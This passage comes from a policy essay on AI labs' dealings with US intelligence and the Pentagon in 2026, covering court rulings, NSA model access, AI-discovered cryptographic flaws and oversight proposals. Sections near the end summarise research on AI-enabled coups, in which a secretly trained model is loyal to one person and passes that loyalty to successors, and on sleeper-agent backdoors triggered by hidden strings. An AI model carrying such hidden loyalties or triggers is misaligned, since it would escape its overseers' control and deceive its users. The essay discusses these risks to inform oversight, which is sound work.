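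In March Lin suspended the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers, because the procurement law is aimed at an "adversary" who may sabotage a system and does not let him forbid contractors' unrelated business. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

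Much of Lin's ruling rests on how the models work. In a four-page memorandum, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during an operation. But a model does not change by itself once the military has installed it, and Anthropic cannot access it. To update it, the company must supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. It then argued that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's hostility in the press. Lin found this argument hard to reconcile with Michael's friendly email of 4 March and the government's continuing interest in Anthropic's newer models.

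On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the dangers of a new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The two courts applied different statutes, so their decisions do not formally contradict each other, but the majority gave the secretary much more discretion to judge risk than Lin did.

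Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Unless it reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, even though Lin rejected the wider measures.

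Unlike most of the earlier cases, this dispute produced a public record while it was still going on. Anthropic learned the government's reasons, challenged them and obtained internal papers. It could do so because it was fighting over an open contract and wanted publicity, and because the government defended its measures in court with an administrative record. When a company accepts the Pentagon's terms, nobody has a reason to file such papers.

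### NSA's access to models

Some parts of the government still worked with Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses a new model called Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before any outsider could use the model, and later gave government partners access. Lin's order cites news reports from that month that NSA had begun deploying Mythos, weeks after Trump had told every agency to stop using the company's technology.

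On 27 August, the day of Lin's ruling, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that NSA has a key role in a new government programme for testing models. Companies take part voluntarily, and NSA's deputy director did not say which ones do.

The agency's role and its wish for access are therefore public, but the kind of access is not. A tester can send questions to a model on the lab's computers, where the lab can keep records and cut off the connection. Or the lab can hand over a copy that the agency runs itself, and then the lab sees nothing, as with Claude Gov. An agency could use such a copy for operations as well as tests.

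The NSA has a legitimate reason to test models that are good at finding security flaws, because it protects the government's most sensitive networks and needs to know what an attacker could do with one. It also breaks into other countries' systems, which the same skill helps with. Nothing published about the programme shows whether the NSA must keep the two purposes separate, or whether it may keep secret the flaws it finds during testing.

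### Former intelligence officials at the labs

The labs also employ people from the agencies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report from November that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired from the intelligence agencies to watch its own staff for "internal risk". OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice the CIA's deputy director.

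The companies' explanation is that foreign governments are trying to steal their technology. In the papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they join. The explanation is plausible, because few people know more about espionage than those who have practised or investigated it.

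These appointments make informal contact easier. Nakasone used to lead Cyber Command, which later awarded OpenAI the $3.5 million contract, and Poulson points out the connection. But nothing public shows that he had any part in the award. Hiring a former official is weak evidence of secret cooperation, because labs would do it whether or not they were cooperating secretly.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

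On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which quantum computers are not expected to break. The agency also said in its notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. They explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each lab had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Both labs had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates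 of discovery. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the new post-quantum standards. Both companies will finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Official statements about the danger seemed to conflict. On 2 December, NSA and two other federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while NSA's own notice described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems". Reuters could not reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The full text of the notice resolves some of the conflict, because NSA was describing the discoveries together with the existing danger from quantum computers. A weakness can also be serious for secrets that must be kept for decades without putting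 bank accounts at immediate risk.

British cybersecurity officials confirmed that the discovery was real and said they saw no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had received a briefing, but he did not reveal what he had learned. He advised people, as a precaution, to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of public-key cryptography that protect most internet traffic. The joint statement leaves open whether elliptic curves are affected, so owners of bitcoin, which uses them to authorise payments, cannot judge their risk.

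The case for handling the discoveries this way is strong. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish the details after the repair. But no single maker can repair a mathematical weakness, and every user has to replace the affected cryptography. Publishing the method now would let others attack everyone who had not yet switched. It could also expose past messages, since NSA has warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. The labs add that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

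The worry is that a few organisations now know where widely used cryptography fails. The Rupture Brief says this knowledge is becoming "the private holding of two AI labs and the government officials they consult". If the NSA learned the methods as well as the fact that the weaknesses exist, it could use those methods against anyone who is slow to replace the cryptography. The joint statement does not make clear how much information the government received. The labs are also withholding the dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot calculate how long officials knew before the public did.

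Several facts make a long period of exclusive access less likely. Two labs found weaknesses independently, so another lab could too. The British government and at least one large internet company know something about the discovery. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the call to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". If people follow this advice, any advantage the NSA has will shrink. With Dual EC, by contrast, the government kept a suspect generator in its standard for years after the warnings.

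Outside cryptographers still cannot check how serious the weaknesses are or whether the public has enough time. They could if the labs published the methods after most users had switched, but the labs have not promised to do this or set a date.

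## Which lessons carry over to AI labs

An AI lab can resemble several of the earlier companies at once. It holds private messages, as Yahoo did, because people confide in its models. It builds products for the government, as Lockheed did. It could also sell customers a product with a hidden weakness, as Crypto AG did. The lessons therefore apply to some of a lab's dealings better than others.

### Three views of companies and state power

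Jon Michaels, a law professor at UCLA, argued in a 2008 article, *All the President's Spies*, that the executive branch can escape legal limits by cooperating informally with companies. He restated the argument in 2018 in *Tech Giants at the Crossroads*, where he called this cooperation "deputization" and distinguished it from obeying a court order. Companies give agencies more ways to gather information. They can also often collect, keep and share personal information under looser rules than the government's, and people tell businesses things they would not tell an official.

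In Michaels's account, companies find it hard to refuse the government because it regulates them and buys from them, and because they do not know what their competitors are offering it. He therefore thinks fixed rules would suit the companies too. They would have to help when the government had gone through some legal process, and only then, and they would have to follow the privacy and transparency laws that bind the government. Some companies may cooperate more willingly. *Many Deaths of Privacy* (2009) quotes the legal scholars Birnhack and Elkin-Koren, who feared an alliance between governments and large online companies that want to protect their dominance.

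Alan Rozenshtein expects large companies to restrain surveillance. They have financial and ideological reasons to resist, and he describes them doing so by insisting on formal procedure, going to court, designing products that make surveillance harder, and rallying legislators and the public. Their resistance also gives Congress, the courts and other parts of the executive branch more chances to intervene. But when a company designs a product so that the company cannot obey even a lawful order, he warns, it overrides a decision that belongs to voters.

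*Cooperation or Resistance?*, a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's 2018 survey of technology and law, provides evidence for both men's views. In January 2006 Google refused a government subpoena for the search queries of millions of users, and it eventually handed over only some of the records. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas. But Google refused just days before it launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it wanted to improve its reputation at home. The chapter also recounts that Western Union began cooperating informally with the government again after September 2001, a quarter of a century after the Church Committee exposed SHAMROCK.

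How a company designs its systems affects which legal fights it takes on. In 2016 Microsoft persuaded an appeals court that an American warrant did not reach emails on its server in Ireland. Microsoft could easily follow such a rule because it stored most data near the customer, while Google and Facebook constantly moved data around the world and would have struggled to comply. Congress changed the law in 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, so Microsoft's victory restrained the government only for a while.

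Rozenshtein's argument applies well to a lab that receives an order for a user's conversations, but a lab that sells an agency a model has no order to challenge.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They worry more about who controls the technology than about surveillance. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A leader could remove that check by replacing them with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of a lab could secretly train a model to serve him and have it build the same loyalty into its successors, including those the army buys. Or a few executives and officials could keep the strongest models to themselves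 and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

History gives some reason to doubt this. The CIA and the BND jointly owned Crypto AG for more than two decades, and neither used it to take over its own country. But Crypto AG supplied information, and people still had to act on it. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to act on information as well as supply it. They say the danger depends on AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025. Part of that gap has closed. AI models have since found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, but no army has replaced its soldiers with robots.

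A more practical criticism is that their argument makes it hard to tell a dangerous monopoly from a sensible delay. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, which let them repair their software before attackers had the same tool but also concentrated a powerful capability in a few hands. The authors want labs to share their strongest systems with several independent parties, but every additional holder could misuse the model or lose it to a thief. The authors also concede that a powerful leader might remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power, though they think some would be hard to remove.

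### How AI differs from a cable or a cipher machine

The telegraph companies gave NSA data, which NSA then needed people to read. In the last years of SHAMROCK, its analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month. If each took five minutes, that was 12,500 hours of work a month, enough for nearly 80 full-time staff. With a few people supervising it, a capable model could read the same telegrams, translate and summarise them, and write software for the next task. A lab can therefore increase an agency's power without handing over anyone's messages, by helping it use the data it already has. FISA and Section 702 mostly govern how agencies collect messages, so they do much less to restrain this kind of help.

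A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computers can run it. AT&T could have disconnected its splitters, but a lab that has delivered its weights to an agency cannot take them back without the agency's cooperation. The lab can only stop supplying new versions. A thief who copies the weights can likewise keep running the model. A model is therefore more like a Crypto AG machine than a cable, because it remains usable even if the company that shipped it later changes its mind.

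Outsiders can test public models by asking them questions, whereas they could not enter Room 641A. But a model may behave well until a prompt contains a secret trigger. If the trigger were one particular string of eight letters, there would be 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities, and a tester who tried a million at random would have about a one in 209,000 chance of finding it. Forethought's coup report notes that researchers have already built such "sleeper agents" as demonstrations. Auditors who can examine the weights, training data and training code have more evidence than testers who can only ask questions. They would also need the version the agency uses, because tests of the public Claude do not necessarily apply to Claude Gov.

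Competition between labs makes exclusive access harder to keep, as the labs' separate discoveries in cryptography showed, but it also lets an agency turn to another lab when one refuses.

### Voluntary deals and the rules for compelled ones

The companies that joined Stellar Wind acted on letters from NSA's director, without the FISA court's approval. Michaels explains how American law makes such arrangements attractive. Under the third-party doctrine, people who share information with a business have no reasonable expectation that it will stay private. An agency therefore needs a court order to take customers' data from an unwilling company but may need none if the company volunteers it.

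The Supreme Court narrowed that gap in June 2018, when it limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States*. The Stored Communications Act also narrows it, by generally forbidding technology companies to disclose the contents of messages without a valid legal demand. It is less clear how far the act protects conversations with an AI model.

The labs could also object that their deals with the Pentagon are nothing like SHAMROCK, because the Pentagon announced them. Compelling companies to supply data doesn't guarantee that agencies will use it properly either, since the FBI ran its improper searches on data that companies had supplied under Section 702.

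Both points are fair, but the public knows about those searches because the statute provided for yearly court review. No court reviews the labs' contracts unless somebody sues. So the lesson carries over, with one change: the Pentagon has told the public that the arrangements exist, but how it uses the models remains secret.

### How many people a secret needs

Secrets last longer when fewer people know them, as Grimes's model of exposure also implies. AI could reduce the number of people who need to know a secret by doing the work of analysts, translators and programmers. Crypto AG's engineers kept repairing its weak ciphers, but an AI system trained to follow instructions might build weak ciphers when told to.

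People who refuse also matter in a crisis. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

The best reply to this worry, made in the same paper, is that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they create records automatically and often reason in writing, and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour. An understanding between two executives leaves much less of a record. But auditing works only if somebody keeps the records, and according to the paper, government contracts often require the lab to retain no data.

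Labs also still employ many people, and some of them speak publicly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns about AI. For now, AI probably reduces the number of people needed to use a secret capability faster than the number needed to build one. A lab would find it hard to hide a secret model from its staff, but secret use of an ordinary model on an agency's own computers might involve only a few officials.

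### Exposure without liability

Customers rarely won anything from the companies that had helped intelligence agencies. Congress gave the telephone companies retroactive immunity, and the Swiss inquiry did not find the cooperation over Crypto AG illegal. A lab's lawyers might reasonably conclude that a secret arrangement with an agency carries little risk of damages, especially if the government can invoke the state secrets privilege.

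Secret cooperation can also have consequences beyond damages. SHAMROCK helped bring about FISA, and the 2013 leaks led internet companies to encrypt the links between their data centres. Labs also depend on researchers who are hard to replace and could leave. Forethought's policy paper suggests that these employees have enough bargaining power to set limits on certain uses of AI and back those limits with boycotts.

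It would be unwise to rely on the risk of exposure to deter AI labs. Foreign customers stayed with American cloud companies after PRISM was revealed, and AT&T's long partnership with the NSA survived the lawsuits over Folsom Street. Exposure has changed laws and products more reliably than it has punished companies, so a lab that cares mainly about its own position may not be deterred much.

### What refusal costs when rivals agree

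Qwest apparently refused to supply call records and stayed in business, though its former chief executive claimed that NSA had punished it. Anthropic is the clearer example for labs. It kept two limits on the use of Claude and lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain, while OpenAI signed an amendment on the day of the president's ban. The Army put the same pressure on ITT in 1945.

Google's experience in 2006 is a counterexample. It resisted a subpoena that its rivals had obeyed, handed over less data than the government wanted, and later listed the episode as its first big stand for users' privacy. But the Justice Department wanted the search queries as evidence in a lawsuit and was not choosing a supplier. Promising to resist is even easier, and Microsoft, Google and Apple did not have to lose a contract to do it. After Reuters revealed Yahoo's search of its customers' mail, all three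 said they would fight a similar order, according to CNAS's *What the U.S. Government Wants from Tech Firms* (2016).

The Pentagon would reject the lesson, since it holds that elected leaders and the military, not suppliers, should decide how to use a lawful tool. Rozenshtein partly shares this concern, warning that companies often have idiosyncratic views on surveillance and that the trust they earn by opposing it may be undeserved.

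This objection is a good reason not to rely on refusal as the main safeguard. It is a less persuasive reason for a lab to agree to everything, since voters cannot judge a use they do not know about. A rule that applied to every lab would serve both sides better, because no lab could win business by being the first to drop a limit, and Congress would have set the limit.

### Telling Congress and opening access

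Congress could require the executive branch to report every significant voluntary agreement with a lab to the intelligence and defence committees. That would address the failure in the U-2 and Stellar Wind cases, where a few legislators learned only an outline and could do little with it. In Representative Jane Harman's account of Stellar Wind, retold in *Is There Any Way to Fix Legislative Oversight of Intelligence Operations?* (Lederman, 2008), officials described the programme to her and seven colleagues, assured them that it was legal, and forbade them to discuss it with their staff or other members. To be useful, reports would therefore have to be in writing and reach whole committees, along with staff who understand the technology.

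The drawback is that more people would know the secret. Adding 50 people to the 3,033 whom NSA had cleared for Stellar Wind would have raised the total by less than 2 percent, but telling 50 more people who owned Crypto AG would have multiplied the few who knew several times over. The security risk is therefore greatest for the secrets that the fewest people know, which are also the ones that overseers are least likely to discover by themselves.

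An executive order of 20 November 2026 requires government contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information, and to follow White House instructions on what to withhold. Agencies should consider cancelling the contracts of companies that don't comply, or barring them from future ones (Will, 2026, *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*). In 1976 Western Union International gave its lists to Bella Abzug's subcommittee against President Ford's wishes. A lab that did the same now might lose its government business.

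Giving more than one branch of government access to the strongest models would directly address the problem of one branch having exclusive access. According to Forethought's policy paper, an executive order lets parts of the government use new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Congress and the courts have no comparable early access. With access to these models, congressional committee staff could check an agency's technical claims and search far more records than they could read themselves.

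Legislatures are attractive targets for foreign spies, and a stolen model could be used against the country that built it. Labs can reduce this risk by letting the other branches use a model on secure computers without giving them the weights. But whoever controls those computers could cut off access or read users' questions, so neither the agency under review nor the lab that supplies it should run them alone.

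### Audits and immunity

Independent audits address a different failure, where overseers know about a programme but have to trust the agency's description of it, as the FISA court did with upstream collection until 2011. Forethought's policy paper proposes keeping comprehensive logs of how the government uses AI models, automatically alerting oversight bodies to suspicious behaviour, and giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, more capacity to examine national security uses. The labs often cannot monitor these uses themselves because they cannot see the prompts.

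Spies would target such logs because an agency's prompts could reveal whom it was watching and what it did not know. Auditors would need high clearances, and the agency would have to store the logs on its most secure networks. An inspector general might also hold a tamper-evident copy. Audits also take time. The paper accepts that some rules would slow adoption and favours those that do little harm to the government's capabilities, since foreign rivals may not accept similar delays.

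Congress should also be wary of promising immunity for voluntary help before anyone knows what the help will be. Forrestal's assurances encouraged the telegraph companies to keep cooperating. After the 2008 law, a company could reasonably hope that Congress would protect it again. Without such promises, a lab's lawyers would have a stronger reason to ask for a proper order.

The drawback is that in an emergency, a lab might wait for paperwork while an attack was under way. FISA already has a reasonable answer, since it protects only a company that has a court order or the attorney general's written certification. Michaels proposes something close to this. It would give labs certainty without protecting agreements that no responsible official was willing to sign.

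### Whistleblower protection in December 2026

A lab engineer with a security clearance who saw something wrong would face a harder choice than Peter Frutiger or Mark Klein did, since showing classified material to a reporter may be a crime. A protected channel to an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees would give that engineer a lawful way to report it.

No federal law yet specifically protects AI employees who report wrongdoing or danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the existing protections. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but not a lab's own staff. Laws for private employees mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal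 acts, though New York's is an exception. California's SB 53 covers AI safety, but only for catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Secret cooperation with an agency doesn't fit these categories well. It may be legal, or its legality may depend on a legal opinion that the employee cannot read, and a programme can search people's messages without injuring anyone.

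The main proposal in Congress is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups back the bill. In it, Grassley criticises the labs' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements.

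In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but extended it to cover contractors as well as employees. By early December neither version had become law. Dille (2026) notes in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that bills Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and that Democrats will then take the majority.

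A separate bill from Senator Peters, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, could matter more to labs that work for the government. It was scheduled for the House on 30 November (Newsroom America, *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills*, 2026), but the House postponed it that day after a member objected that too few members were present (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026). Officials on the government's side of a contract may also face new limits on disclosure. In September, the administration was considering much wider use of nondisclosure agreements, and Virginia Democrats proposed letting federal whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking one (Wagner, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, 2026).

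Protecting people who report secrets also creates security risks. An employee may misunderstand a legitimate operation, or a foreign agent may use a complaint to learn who handles what. Allowing reports only to cleared recipients reduces both risks, but it works only if those recipients can act. An inspector general who depends on the agency for files, or a legislator who is not allowed to consult her own staff, could receive an accurate warning and be unable to check it, as the Swiss police were in 1977.
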